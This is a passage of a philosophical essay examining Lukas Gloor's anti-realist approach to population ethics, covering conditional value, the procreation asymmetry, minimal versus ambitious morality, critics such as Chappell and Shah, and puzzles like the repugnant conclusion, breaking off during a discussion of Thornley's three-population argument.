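# Lukas Gloor's "Population Ethics Without Axiology" and longtermism without moral realism

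## What does Gloor reject, and on what grounds?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices about how many people will live and who they will be. Couples make such choices when they decide whether to have a child, and governments do when they fund contraception or set climate policy. Most philosophers who study these choices look for an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. In his 2022 essay "Population Ethics Without Axiology", Lukas Gloor argued that no such theory is correct for everyone. Gloor, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale, published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can.

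The essay builds on Gloor's *Sequence on moral anti-realism* (Gloor, 2020), which argued against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. He set aside versions of realism that would make little difference to how people live and concentrated on those he considered "worthy of the name". In April 2022 he announced that the sequence, by then nine posts long, was finished, and summed it up by saying that morality is "real" but under-defined. He calls a question under-defined when it has several defensible answers and no uniquely correct one. Other answers can still be wrong; in his example, nobody could pass off sorting pebbles as altruism. Later that year, the essay applied this idea to the creation of new people.

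### The search for a population axiology

The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the candidates in *Population axiology*. She describes an outcome by listing everyone who ever lives and giving each of them a number for how well their life goes. When the same number of people exist whatever we do, adding these numbers and averaging them produce the same ranking. When the number of people varies, the two methods can produce different rankings. Totalists rank outcomes by the sum, so one more happy life improves the world if nobody else loses by it. Averagists rank outcomes by the average, which has implausible implications. If ten people are at level 100, adding one miserable person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people with decent lives at 50 lowers it to 75, so the averagist has to prefer adding the miserable person.

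Defenders of person-affecting views think that we should care about benefiting people who exist or will exist anyway, and that adding happy people is neutral. Greaves finds it remarkably hard to turn this idea into an acceptable ranking, and she illustrates the problem with an example from John Broome. Suppose that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then a world with that person added at wellbeing level 5 is as good as the original, and so is a world with the same person added at level 100. The two enlarged worlds must therefore be equally good, which is absurd, since the second is far better for her and no worse for anyone else.

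The problem is general, since philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking can meet all of a set of conditions that look compelling individually. Two of the conditions Greaves lists are enough for a simple example. The first is that adding people with lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off, does not make an outcome worse. The second is that, between populations of equal size, a perfectly equal one with more total well-being is better. Start with a million people at well-being level 100 and add 99 million at level 1. By the first condition, the result is no worse, and its total well-being is 199 million. By the second, 100 million people all at level 2 would be better still, because they are perfectly equal and their total is 200 million. If every pair of outcomes can be ranked and the ranking is transitive, then 100 million lives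 barely worth living are better than a million excellent ones, which is a version of what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of the two conditions or one of these assumptions about ranking.

Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology looks like choosing which intuition one is least reluctant to give up. She warns that dropping axiology does not avoid the problem, because Gustaf Arrhenius has proved parallel results about which option one *ought to choose*, with no mention of better and worse. So a person who follows Gloor and then adopts a complete rule for creating people will still have to break one of the conditions. But Gloor can offer another explanation of the deadlock. If the conditions express things that different people care about to different degrees, there was never much reason to expect one ranking to win.

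### Goals in place of intrinsic value

Gloor objects that people who take what he calls the "axiology-focused" approach first settle what has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake, and only then ask whether rights, duties or facts about who exists matter as well. They usually give good experiences as the example of intrinsic value. Totalists and their opponents can argue this way for decades without either side questioning the premise that something is good regardless of anyone's interests. Gloor quotes an introduction to utilitarianism by effective altruists who ask how a universe of flourishing lives could fail to be better than a barren rock. He denies that there is a standpoint belonging to nobody from which to compare the two, so he isn't claiming that the rock is just as good.

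Gloor replaces intrinsic value with conditional value, meaning that things are good because they serve the interests or goals of someone who exists or will exist. "Interests" here include what a person needs to flourish, even if she never makes it one of her aims. His account of goals comes from the eighth post of his sequence, *The Life-Goals Framework*, where a life goal is an objective that someone pursues for its own sake and with a strategic mindset. She protects it from change, cares about it outside working hours, and looks for better ways to reach it.

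Gloor thinks people can differ in their life goals without anyone being mistaken. He compares adopting a life goal to choosing between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home. A person may already know all about the cold, the queues and the fun, but she still has to decide whether comfort or an active life matters more to her. She does this by reframing the options until one feels like her own. People choose careers in much the same way, and Gloor sees no change in method when they choose what to live for.

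Gloor argues that if one person longs to live forever and another is at peace with dying at ninety, few effective altruists would insist that one of them must be wrong. Yet they tend to assume so when two people disagree about population ethics. He finds these attitudes hard to reconcile and recommends keeping the freedom to choose one's goals. But the comparison is weaker than he suggests, because seeking immortality, unlike creating a billion people, is largely a person's own business. Someone could leave others entirely free to run their own lives and still believe there is a right answer about what they may do to, or for, everybody else.

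Gloor credits the philosopher Peter Railton with the best case for a single correct account of impartial good. Railton tried to base that account on goals. He conceded that what is good for a person depends on that person, and proposed that the moral point of view takes everyone's good together. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor replies that this sum is not well specified. People have conflicting and half-formed wants, so a theorist must decide which of them count as preferences. Satisfying a preference can also fail to benefit the person who holds it, as when an activist would sacrifice her own well-being for her cause. Most importantly, giving everyone's interests equal weight requires already knowing whose interests there are.

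When the people are fixed and their goals are settled, concern for those goals gives fairly clear guidance, which is to help people get what they want. Population ethics also deals with decisions to create people, which change both how many goals there will be and which ones. Some possible people would gladly risk a bad life for the chance of a happy one, while others would rather never exist than run a small risk of intense suffering. Replying to a reader of the essay, Gloor described a happy Buddhist monk who does not mind whether he came into existence. If a happy life counts only when the person living it is grateful for it, creating the monk achieves nothing, while creating an equally happy entrepreneur with a hunger for life achieves a great deal. A theorist can count gratitude or disregard it, but the goals of the people concerned do not settle which, because the decision determines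 whose goals there will be.

Gloor is left with two perspectives. Existing and sure-to-exist people want various things from the future, and possible people, if they came to exist, would have views about how their creators had treated them. Any way of merging the two involves a judgment call. He thinks everyone owes others a basic respect for their goals, and that people who want to go further must choose an ideal of altruism for themselves.

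### What he takes from Frick and Heyd

The idea of conditional value comes from Johann Frick. His Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), defended the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have strong moral reason not to create a miserable life but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be happy. He later published the central argument as an article, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Frick argues against teleologists, who think the only proper response to something good is to bring about as much of it as possible. A teleologist about well-being sees no deep difference between making existing people happier and making more happy people, since both add well-being to the world.

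Frick tests this attitude on other values. Justice matters, yet it would be absurd to create people so that they could treat one another justly. In his main example, I have reason to keep the promises I make, but no reason to make a promise merely because I could keep it. The reason depends on my having promised someone. Frick thinks that reasons to benefit people work the same way. Well-being matters because people matter, he argues, and a person matters because of properties such as having a good of her own and being able to choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so in a world without her, her missing happiness is no cause for moral concern.

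Frick must also explain the other half of the asymmetry: why it is wrong to create someone whose life will be wretched, if all such reasons depend on the person existing. He answers by giving the reason this logical form: I have reason to (if I create a person, make sure that her life is worth living). I have reason to make the whole conditional true, and I can do that by creating a happy person or by creating nobody. If every life I could give her would be miserable, I can do it only by creating nobody, so I have a reason not to create her. Similarly, he says, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but owning one is not a reason to climb it.

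Gloor adopts Frick's criticism of teleology but not most of his positive theory. Gloor does not think the asymmetry binds everyone, and he allows that a person may adopt totalism as a personal ideal. Frick's criticism also supports Gloor's anti-realism less than it might seem to, because Frick accepts that some outcomes are better than others. In his dissertation, Frick derives a ranking of outcomes from our reasons for choosing between them, and he holds that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. A reader could accept everything Frick says against promoting well-being and still believe in objective value.

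Gloor takes a more radical thought from the philosopher David Heyd. In *Genethics* (1992), Heyd recalls that he already doubted whether ethical theory extends to "genesis choices", his term for decisions about creating people, when he was marking student papers on the subject in the late 1960s. In a passage Gloor quotes, Heyd asks whether value attaches only to beings like us or also to states of the world. If it attaches only to such beings, a world before anyone exists offers no basis for a comparison. Heyd illustrates the point with the book of Genesis, where God sees that creation is very good. Heyd asks whether it is good for God, good for the humans, or simply good. Gloor rejects "simply good" as an option.

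Greaves has a counterexample to views of this kind, in which two possible future populations are equal in size and share no members, but one lives in bliss and the other in torment. On a view she attributes to Heyd, outcomes with different people in them are incomparable, so neither future is better. She thinks this rejects too much, and she is right. Gloor is less exposed to the objection than Heyd, because he still considers the perspective of possible people. On his account, a question stays open only where defensible ideals disagree, and the future of torment can be condemned by a totalist, by someone who cares only about preventing bad lives, and by a defender of a person-affecting view who refuses to create people destined for misery.

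### What "objective" means

Before publishing the essay, Gloor shared a summary of it in a forum discussion with Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher who had written against person-affecting views. Shah objected that Gloor was using "objective axiology" to mean three different things: an axiology that is universal (true no matter who is deciding), one that is complete (gives an answer in every situation), and one that is aggregative (scores each world by adding up the welfare of the people in it). Shah said he wanted a complete axiology but didn't need a universal one, because "good" in his argument could mean good according to the person deciding.

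Gloor accepted the distinction. He said he argues "hard" only against universal truth and "softly" against the other two, which he considers legitimate to want so long as nobody treats them as compulsory. He added that they are linked psychologically. Philosophers who expect all careful thinkers to converge on one theory will favour simple theories, even ones with strange results, because intuitions vary too much between people to serve as common ground.

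Gloor does not draw out the consequences of this concession. Whether a ranking is universal is a separate question from whether it is complete. A person may hold a complete ranking as her own ideal and claim no authority for it over others. A realist may hold that one ranking is true for everyone but has gaps, and Greaves mentions philosophers who hope to escape the impossibility theorems by allowing such gaps. A realist can therefore accept open questions about whom to create, so such questions do not show that value depends on goals.

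Richard Ngo, another researcher who writes on ethics, made a related point in the comments on the essay: someone who thinks that no axiology is objectively correct can still have one. For instance, a hedonist may value pleasant experiences whether or not the people having them want them, while regarding hedonism as only her own outlook. Ngo suspected that Gloor had confused whether a standard depends on the person who acts on it with whether it depends on the wishes of those it concerns. Gloor replied that his framework leaves room for such a hedonist. He admitted that "Population Ethics Without an Objective Axiology", a title he had used in a draft, would have been more accurate, and said he had shortened it to make it catchier.

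Ngo's point applies to more than the title, because anti-realism does not establish the premise that ethics is about interests and goals. An anti-realist hedonist would reject that premise without making an error by anti-realist standards, so Gloor has to defend it separately. In the exchange, he retreated to a modest version of it, which is that when people's goals are fixed and clear, anyone trying to do good will in practice end up doing much of what those people want.

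### Chappell's objections

Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends moral realism, thinks the promise analogy shows the opposite of what Frick intended. Making a promise and keeping it gains nothing, because keeping it only avoids the badness of breaking it. That is why nobody makes promises just to keep them. If people are like promises, a human life can go wrong but can never count in favour of its own existence. In *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Chappell calls this an "appallingly nihilistic" view of the value of humanity.

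Chappell also attacks the reasoning behind the analogy. Frick says that if a person never exists, her missing happiness is nothing to lament. By the same reasoning, her missing misery is nothing to welcome, yet Frick agrees that the misery she would suffer is a reason against creating her. He can agree because he lets us, from a world where she does not exist, count her suffering in another world against bringing that world about. Chappell sees no principled reason why we can't likewise count her flourishing in favour of bringing about a world where she flourishes. The objection seems to me to succeed against Frick's argument from absence, and Frick himself acknowledges that his account of conditional standards would beg the question without that argument.

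Others have criticised Frick's case on different grounds. Aaron (2022) denies that promising and the other proposed parallels support his view. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise his use of conditional reasons, though they consider his account better than earlier ones.

Gloor replied in the comments to the point about promises. He reads the analogy as one about the responsibilities that creators take on. A good parent does what she owes her child and also makes the world better for the child who now exists, so conscientious care involves more than avoiding a wrong. He repeated that the asymmetry is only a default in his framework, which a committed totalist may set aside. This reply protects Gloor's position but weakens Frick's. Gloor needs only the claim that nobody is *required* to treat happy lives as something to multiply, and that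 claim can stand if the analogy fails, though it then has to rest on his anti-realism.

Chappell's other objection on this point is that we need only a reason to prefer one possible world to another, not a mysterious property of goodness of the kind the philosopher G. E. Moore believed in. He thinks any beneficent agent has some reason to prefer a world because it contains happy people who would otherwise never exist. Gloor said that the rephrasing changed nothing for him, since "preferable" would be just as much a bedrock concept as "good". He would accept calling an outcome preferable if philosophically sophisticated people trying to work out morality would come to agree that it is, but he doubts that anything in the contested parts of ethics meets that test. The two disagree about whether every beneficent agent has the reason Chappell describes. Gloor can grant that totalists have a reason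 to prefer the world with more happy people, but he denies that beneficence as such commits a person to that preference, because wanting to benefit others leaves open whether those others include people who might never exist.

Chappell makes the realist case at more length in a forum debate about metaethics. He argues that some goals are more rationally warranted than others, much as some beliefs are, and that promoting happiness is more warranted than promoting misery. His opponent replied that belief has a built-in aim, truth, and that ethics has none. Chappell answered with a puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. It is reasonable to expect the next decade's emeralds to be green and unreasonable to expect them to be grue, but someone who expects grue emeralds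 is also aiming at the truth. Chappell thinks that if there are facts about which of these expectations is reasonable, facts about which goals are reasonable are no stranger.

Chappell also objects that anti-realists abolish questions people really ask. A person may know exactly what two moral theories imply and still wonder which is better justified. Gloor can accommodate part of this, because he thinks she can be truly uncertain about what she would value if she were wiser and better informed. But if her question would remain after all such reflection, he says in *The Life-Goals Framework* that his framework cannot express it, and he denies that it is meaningful. Chappell concedes that neither side could persuade the other on this most basic disagreement. The population essay doesn't resolve it either, so it gives realist readers little reason to change their minds.

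### From no single answer to equally good ones

Gloor rejects the idea that one axiology is correct for everyone. He also claims that several views of population ethics are "equally defensible", and he defends this further claim in an endnote, where he admits that he is not certain. Equal defensibility is his default, and he would find it surprising to discover a single moral truth. Facts alone do not yield values, so any moral theory needs a starting assumption about what to care about. Gloor starts from interests and goals, and he knows of no uncontested principle for extending them to cases where the goals are not yet fixed. He therefore expects the matter to stay open. Even if a future philosopher won everyone over with a brilliant argument, he remarks, one could wonder whether she was just good at rhetoric.

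This inference is too quick, because one view could be more defensible than the others even if no principle is uncontested. Gloor's own framework has room for such differences. He allows that some answers are plainly wrong and that a person can hold a goal because of false beliefs or bad arguments. The standards that rule out some answers might also rank the rest. One ideal could rest on fewer factual errors than another, or fit better with its holder's other beliefs. Gloor would have to compare the remaining views to show that they are *equally* defensible, and he does not do so in the endnote.

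Gloor's remark about rhetoric also fits poorly with what he told Chappell. He told Chappell that agreement among sophisticated thinkers is what it would take for an outcome to be preferable, but in the endnote he suggests that such agreement might still prove nothing. He has said that the agreement test can be defended against this worry. If it can, future agreement would be evidence against him, and he should treat parity as a prediction about how the arguments will turn out.

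There is better support for the weaker claim that several ideals are defensible and that nobody has an argument that should compel people who hold one to adopt another. This claim is enough for most of what Gloor wants, including his defence of people who focus on those who already exist. A convinced anti-realist who accepts it can still argue that totalism, or one of its rivals, has the better case by standards that nearly everyone shares.

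## How does the framework tell anyone what to do?

If several ideals of altruism are defensible, each person still has to decide how to act, and people who choose different ideals have to live together. Gloor deals with this by dividing morality into two parts. Minimal morality, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk", applies to everyone. It means respecting other people's interests and goals even when they differ from one's own. This takes little effort, so a person can do it and devote the rest of her life to chess. Ambitious morality is optional, and is for people who want to do "the most moral/altruistic thing".

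*The Life-Goals Framework* gives the example of a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives on her ward but never asks whether she could save more by planning her career differently or by donating to fight poverty. Gloor would call saving lives part of her life plan but not yet a life goal.

Gloor has admitted that the names "minimal morality" and "ambitious morality" are unfortunate, because they suggest different amounts of the same thing. He thinks of minimal morality as cooperation. It resembles contractualism, which bases moral rules on what people could agree to live by, but he appeals to an instinct for fairness rather than a bargain for mutual advantage. People can extend this fairness to animals and future generations, even though they will never return the favour. He thinks of ambitious morality as care, which means finding out what is best for others and doing it.

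### Where cooperation and care come apart

Suppose a friend badly wants to open a bakery. Someone who merely cooperates with her won't interfere and will perhaps help. Someone devoted to her good will do more, but he will also support the bakery, because she probably knows better than he does what is good for her. Gloor adds that this holds only if the helper has roughly as much power as she does. An ordinary helper can do little better than support her plans, but one who could grant any wish would have to choose among her wishes.

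Gloor imagines John, an effective altruist who wants to spend all his efforts on improving the world. John's friends could support that goal and let him wear himself out, or put his wellbeing first and tell him to rest. Gloor replies that it would always be better if John did well while achieving his aims. That is true, but it gives his friends no guidance when he can't have both.

Cooperation and care diverge more when there are no settled goals to respect, which can happen because a person has not worked out what she wants or because the decision is about whom to create. Someone who only wants to cooperate can then pick any permissible option, but an altruist wants to know which option is best and has to supply part of the answer herself.

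Gloor confines ambitious morality to these gaps. He thinks it would be "preposterous" to force someone into an experience machine, a device that feeds its user pleasant illusions, and call this care. A hedonist may rely on hedonism when she considers what sort of lives to create, but she may not use it to overrule people who want something other than pleasure. Gloor concludes that altruists with different ideals will never endorse violating minimal morality, but he reaches this conclusion by restricting which ideals count as acceptable. Utilitarians usually apply their theory to every choice, even when other people's wishes are clear, so they would have to narrow it to fit his framework.

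### The settlers and the court hearing

Gloor conveys the perspective of existing and sure-to-exist people by imagining settlers with advanced technology in front of a giant garden. They have unused land and a long future, and they must decide what to do with both while weighing risks, such as the chance that some of their communities will turn into dystopias. Gloor sees their decision as a question about meaning and purpose more than a moral one, though it is also a moral question for any settlers who have made altruism their goal.

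The people the settlers create will be at their mercy, as children are at their parents'. Gloor thinks even minimally decent creators would reject the principle that might makes right, so he imagines a court hearing in which possible people address their potential creators. Nobody can consult people who don't exist, so he supposes that they come into existence and that we then ask them to compare their lives with never having been born. He grants that this comparison is very subjective and says that is partly his point.

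In this court, possible people can make complaints and appeals. A complaint is an objection that anyone who cares about fairness cannot defensibly ignore, even if she has no other concern for the person making it. Gloor gives three examples:

- Don't create minds that regret being born.
- Don't leave new minds with their interests only somewhat fulfilled if you could easily have given them better circumstances.
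- Don't create minds destined for constant misery, even if you also give them a strict preference for existing.

These rules exempt creators who acted on a defensible view of what is best for possible people. A totalist may therefore create many slightly happy people instead of a few very happy ones.

A miserable mind that wants to exist is a problem for the courtroom picture, because it would not complain. Gloor considers the related case of slaves engineered not to mind hard work in miserable conditions. He argues that people would design such a mind only to get away with not caring about its well-being, and that this motive is indefensible. Most people would agree with his verdict, but it does not come from asking the slave, so it needs a standard of flourishing that the slave may not share. Gloor's broad notion of interests allows for such a standard but does not specify it, and he lists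 the lack of a precise account of interests and goals among the limitations of his proposal.

An appeal is anything a possible person might ask of someone who already wants to benefit her. Some possible people would gamble on a happy life, and they ask for the best chance of getting one. Others would rather not exist than risk a bad life, and they ask their creators to minimise that risk. An altruist who wants to do what is best for possible people has to decide which appeal to put first, but minimal morality allows creators to decline both.

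### Three ideals and the athlete's choice

Gloor describes three ideals that an altruist might adopt, without claiming the list is complete. Someone with a person-affecting ideal devotes her "caring budget" to people who exist or are sure to exist. She avoids giving possible people grounds for complaint but does not act on their appeals. A totalist counts the appeals of possible people as much as those of existing people, and gives priority to those who would see a happy existence as a benefit. An anti-natalist gives possible people the same weight but sides with those who don't mind never existing and want to avoid a bad life. Gloor calls all three "subjectivist" because their holders adopt them as personal ideals, not as truths binding on everyone.

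Gloor points out that if an altruist weighed everyone's appeals equally, those of possible people would dominate because there are so many of them, so in practice she has to decide whether her altruism is mainly about people who will exist anyway. He compares her to a utilitarian parent who puts humanity first but would not neglect her children so badly that she violated every defensible idea of decent parenting. Similarly, a person-affecting altruist owes possible people some consideration, and a totalist owes some to existing people.

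One reader objected that parents have special reasons to favour their own children. They can hardly help loving them, and a world in which parents neglected their children would go badly even by utilitarian standards. Neither point is a reason to favour existing people over possible ones. The objection is fair, and the comparison with parents cannot show that the three ideals are equally good. But Gloor can still use the comparison to show that someone may put one group first without disregarding the other.

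Gloor uses an analogy to explain why someone might commit to one of these ideals even if she believes that none is uniquely correct. A person has dreamed since childhood of becoming ideally fit. She then learns that a sprinter, a marathon runner and someone who minimises her risk of heart disease are fit in different ways, and that she cannot excel in all of them at once. She may stay undecided, or she may ask which kind of fitness attracts her most and train for that. She can choose the marathon without believing that sprinters have misunderstood fitness.

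Gloor thinks moral motivation can work the same way, because it often starts from something concrete. Many effective altruists began with Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give money to save children far away. Someone moved by this argument wants to help people, and she can still want to after learning that philosophers will never agree about population ethics. If none of the ideals attracts her, she can adopt what *The Life-Goals Framework* calls an indirectly specified life goal, such as acting on whatever she would conclude after long reflection in good conditions. Gloor warns that even after long reflection, she might still find several options open.

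The analogy is a good answer to the charge that committing to an ideal would be irrational, but it is less helpful when ideals conflict. Sprinters and marathon runners can share a track, whereas a totalist may want to fill a galaxy with happy people while an anti-natalist wants to leave it empty. The framework therefore depends heavily on the rules that people with opposed ideals follow when dealing with one another.

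### A couple deciding whether to have children

A couple could raise a child in reasonable comfort but might be unsure whether they want one. Under minimal morality, they are free to decide against it for any reason, since people can choose their own goals. They are also free to have eight children, even though each would get a smaller share of the family's resources, provided the parents can cope and can expect the children to be happy.

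Would-be parents must not have a child and abandon it, or choose to have an unhappy child when they could have had a happier one with almost no extra effort. The second rule is puzzling because the happier child would be a different person. Gloor judges such cases largely by how much effort the alternative would take. It is objectionable for would-be parents to refuse to wait a few months when waiting would spare their child a serious illness. It would be commendable but not mandatory for a twenty-year-old who badly wants a child to wait fifteen years for a technology that makes babies happier.

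The couple might also be committed altruists. With a person-affecting ideal, they would consider people who will exist anyway, such as a daughter who longs for a brother, or strangers who could benefit from the money another child would cost. As totalists, they would count the new child's expected happiness as a reason to have it, then ask whether their time and money could do more good elsewhere. As anti-natalists, they would focus on the risk that the child's life would go badly, and would not let the child's probable happiness make up for it. If one is a totalist and the other an anti-natalist, they may try to persuade each other but may not lie about contraception.

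Gloor holds that under minimal morality, parents owe their child a high degree of care once it is born. This is surprising because he describes minimal morality as low-demanding, and raising a child takes many years of work. He could reply that the parents took on the duty by creating someone who depends on them, and that people who don't want the duty can usually avoid it. Minimal morality would then be undemanding because people can mostly choose whether to take on its heavier duties.

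### Why should minimal morality have authority?

Gloor maintains that minimal morality has its own authority and is not just a less demanding version of someone's ideal. Chappell asked him why anyone should give greater authority to a standard that isn't guided by "the correct ambitious morality." He thinks morality may well require everyone to make the world vastly better if they can do so with little sacrifice or effort. In his view, ambitious people differ only in being willing to put in more effort than morality requires.

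Shah made a related proposal in the discussion under his post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (2022), where he argued that people with such intuitions will accept a series of trades that leaves them poorer. He would design a minimal morality by asking which principles ambitious morality would recommend for everyone to agree on and follow. He doubted that the result would be person-affecting, and expected something closer to a rule that new people should have lives well above barely worth living.

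Gloor gave both critics much the same answer. If two thoughtful people hold different ideals and each derives a minimal morality from her own, they end up with two minimal moralities, neither fair to people who hold the other ideal. This is less damaging to Shah than it sounds, because he too was looking for principles that everyone could accept. But there may be many such sets of principles. A totalist would be tempted to propose the set that leads to the most happy lives, and an anti-natalist the set that leads to the fewest bad ones. Gloor is right that a fair procedure should not let either of them choose the set alone.

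The answer is weaker against Chappell, who believes that one ideal may be correct. Gloor conceded that he would agree with Chappell if he thought ambitious morality were well specified, so their dispute on this point stems from their disagreement about moral realism. But realists need not discard minimal morality, since they may be unsure which ideal is correct, as Chappell suggested in passing, and they too gain from cooperating with people who disagree.

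Chappell also doubted that anyone can find a neutral standard. He called attempts such as public reason liberalism, which tries to justify political rules by reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept, "notoriously question-begging". Gloor is open to the same criticism. He describes minimal morality as the largest common denominator of attempts to specify ambitious morality, yet he dismisses an ideal as misapplied when its holder would override other people's clear wishes. This excludes a hedonist who favours compulsory experience machines before the search for common ground begins. Gloor replied that the cluster of ideas around "don't be a jerk" is easy to recognise, and that people can agree on it more easily because it is so undemanding.

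That reply is also his best justification for minimal morality as an anti-realist. "Don't be a jerk" is a moral claim, and on his view it cannot be true independently of what people care about. He told Shah that it is the closest we can come to something objective, because philosophically sophisticated people could all agree on it. Such agreement is plausible for rules against killing people or wrecking their plans, but less plausible for the rules about creating people, since a totalist may deny that creating happy people is always optional. Gloor acknowledges that the nature and justification of minimal morality "could be clearer".

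### How far it reaches, and people who don't care

Gloor also admits that the limits of minimal morality are fuzzy. It is mostly about not harming people, but he sees no principled reason why it should never include a duty to help. He accepts that it covers saving the drowning child, and he thinks anyone who could greatly further others' goals by pressing a button would be a jerk not to. But he considers it defensible to choose the lesser of several evils, or to thwart someone's goals when avoiding this would be quite demanding.

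These answers leave open how much people must give to strangers. Each donation may cost a donor no more than a ruined pair of shoes, but she could keep donating until she had little left. Gloor could say that minimal morality limits the total sacrifice as well as the cost of each rescue, but he does not say what the limit is. He considers fuzzy boundaries harmless compared with questions on which defensible views give opposite answers. But the difference between requiring a comfortable person to give away a hundredth of her income and requiring a third is too large to be just a fuzzy boundary, and people who agree that nobody should be a jerk will disagree about how much she must give.

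If someone doesn't care about other people's goals at all, Gloor can call their behaviour antisocial, disrespectful and selfish, and he expects this to be enough for many people. He concedes that there may be no "gotcha" argument against someone with a Machiavellian outlook, and that everyone else will have to band together to stop such people from gaining too much influence. Realists can add that such a person is ignoring a reason he really has, but telling him so is no more likely to change his behaviour.

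A sincere altruist who thinks her ideal matters more than fairness is a harder case. Gloor compares people with different ideals to supporters of rival political parties. A Democrat who also believes in democracy will not poison her Republican neighbour's tea on election day, and someone whose ideal is to prevent suffering can likewise "cast a vote" for the future she wants without imposing it on others. Gloor adds that wanting to do more for others gives people no reason to think minimal morality wrong, only incomplete. That is probably true of most people who want to do more. But an altruist can agree that her ideal is personal and still care about it more than about the goals of those who stand in its way. *The Life-Goals Framework* warns that outcome-focused goals can lead to extremism when people feel justified in overriding others' life goals. Gloor can condemn such an altruist by the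 standards of minimal morality, but he has not given her a reason to put those standards first.

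## How does it handle the standard puzzles of population ethics?

Philosophers usually judge a theory of population ethics by what it implies in a few well-known cases. Person-affecting views do poorly in them, and critics conclude that these views cannot say what is best for the people we might create. Gloor agrees but thinks they don't need to, because a person-affecting altruist owes possible people only minimal morality. The puzzles therefore test whether that low standard gives acceptable answers.

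### The procreation asymmetry

Gloor gives two reasons why minimal morality forbids creating miserable people but does not require creating happy ones.

One reason to treat creating miserable people differently from creating happy people is how much each rule demands. A rule against pushing children into ponds leaves a person free to do almost anything else, but helping a child who is already drowning requires a specific action. Similarly, a rule against creating miserable people restricts her very little, whereas a duty to create happy people could take over her life. Gloor calls this asymmetry weak, and it disappears when creating someone happy would require no sacrifice.

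Gloor considers his other reason more substantial. Possible people have no shared view of whether they would want to exist. Someone who creates a person who hates being alive has singled him out from everyone she might have created, and she cannot excuse this by telling him that somebody else would have been happy in his place. If she creates nobody, she does less than she could for the possible people who would have been grateful for life. But she has not singled out any of them, and other possible people would not have minded never existing.

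One reader objected that if only existing preferences matter, creating a miserable person should be neutral too, since it need not frustrate anyone's existing preferences. Adler (2024) describes a more general form of the problem in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*. If one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone, and existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, then adding people makes the world neither better nor worse, even if their lives are terrible. Adler prefers the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. But he finds that ranking outcomes by people's gains and losses then leads to the repugnant conclusion, if well-being is measurable.

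Gloor avoids the reader's objection because minimal morality also covers what new people would say once they existed, and a wretched person would have a complaint. But a totalist can ask, in a version of Chappell's objection to Frick, why the gratitude of happy people doesn't count in favour of creating them. Gloor can answer that fairness is about not giving anyone cause for complaint, and people who are never created can't complain. This account of fairness is reasonable, and it gives his argument most of its support. The variety of possible people gives it less, because most believers in the asymmetry would deny that we had to create anyone even if everyone we could create were sure to love life.

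### The repugnant conclusion and the pinprick

The repugnant conclusion is that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Gloor complains that people who discuss it rarely say whether the excellent lives already exist. If someone proposes to turn an existing paradise into a larger and less happy society, minimal morality forbids it unless enough of the inhabitants agree. If settlers are deciding how to populate a distant galaxy, minimal morality permits either population. A totalist will prefer the larger one, while other altruists may prefer the smaller one, have no preference, or want to know what existing people think.

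It makes sense to treat these cases differently, because people lose what they already have only in the first. But Gloor's verdict on that case is about an act, and a totalist can accept it while still believing that the larger population would be better. His verdict on the second case doesn't resolve the original puzzle. Gloor is comfortable with this, since he has always found the repugnant conclusion much less troubling when it involves only new people far away.

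His protection for the existing paradise also has a gap. Suppose each generation has more children than the last and leaves them slightly less happy. No living person loses anything, and Gloor allows parents to have large families even if each child gets less. After enough generations, the paradise becomes a vast population with lives barely worth living. This would be objectionable under minimal morality only if people along the way cared about what their society would become, though many probably would.

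A harsher version, the very repugnant conclusion, adds many lives of torment to the larger population. Gloor says his view blocks it, and it does when the paradise already exists. If the galaxy starts out empty, the tormented people would have a complaint. But Gloor exempts creators who act on a defensible view of what is best for possible people as a whole, and a totalist could claim that exemption.

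The pinprick argument is an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is all that matters. A negative utilitarian seems committed to preferring an empty world to a paradise where one inhabitant suffers a single pinprick. Gloor's answer again depends on whether the paradise already exists. If it does, its inhabitants want to go on living, and minimal morality forbids wiping them out. If it doesn't, he thinks an anti-natalist who could create it by pressing a button should arguably still do so, because some existing people would very much want it to exist and, by her own standards, the only harm would be a pinprick.

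This verdict is humane, but it depends entirely on what onlookers want. If nobody else cared, or if the anti-natalist were the last person alive, she could decline to press the button. Some of the onlookers may also be anti-natalists, and Gloor does not say how to weigh their wishes against those of people who want the paradise.

### A choice between three populations

Elliott Thornley's *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024, written as EJT) presents an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis that adding happy people is good. In the argument, a hundred people already exist, and someone can either leave them as they are or create ten billion more people in one of two ways. The numbers in the table are levels of well-being, and every life in it is happy.

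| Outcome | The hundred existing people | Ten billion possible people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, since the hundred gain a point each and the newcomers are all happy. C seems better than B, because the hundred lose only a point each while ten billion people gain 59. So C is better than A. But the only difference between them is that C has ten billion more happy people, so adding those people must be good, which contradicts person-affecting views.

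Defenders of these views can reply that the ranking depends on which other options are available. B is better than A when those are the only options, but once C is available, choosing B is unjust to the ten billion, who could have been at 100. Thornley finds this unconvincing because the ten billion are as well off in B as everyone else. They are harmed only in a technical sense, in which giving a stranger £10 harms him if one could have given him £11. Making this reply also means rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that whether B is better than A should not depend on whether C is available.

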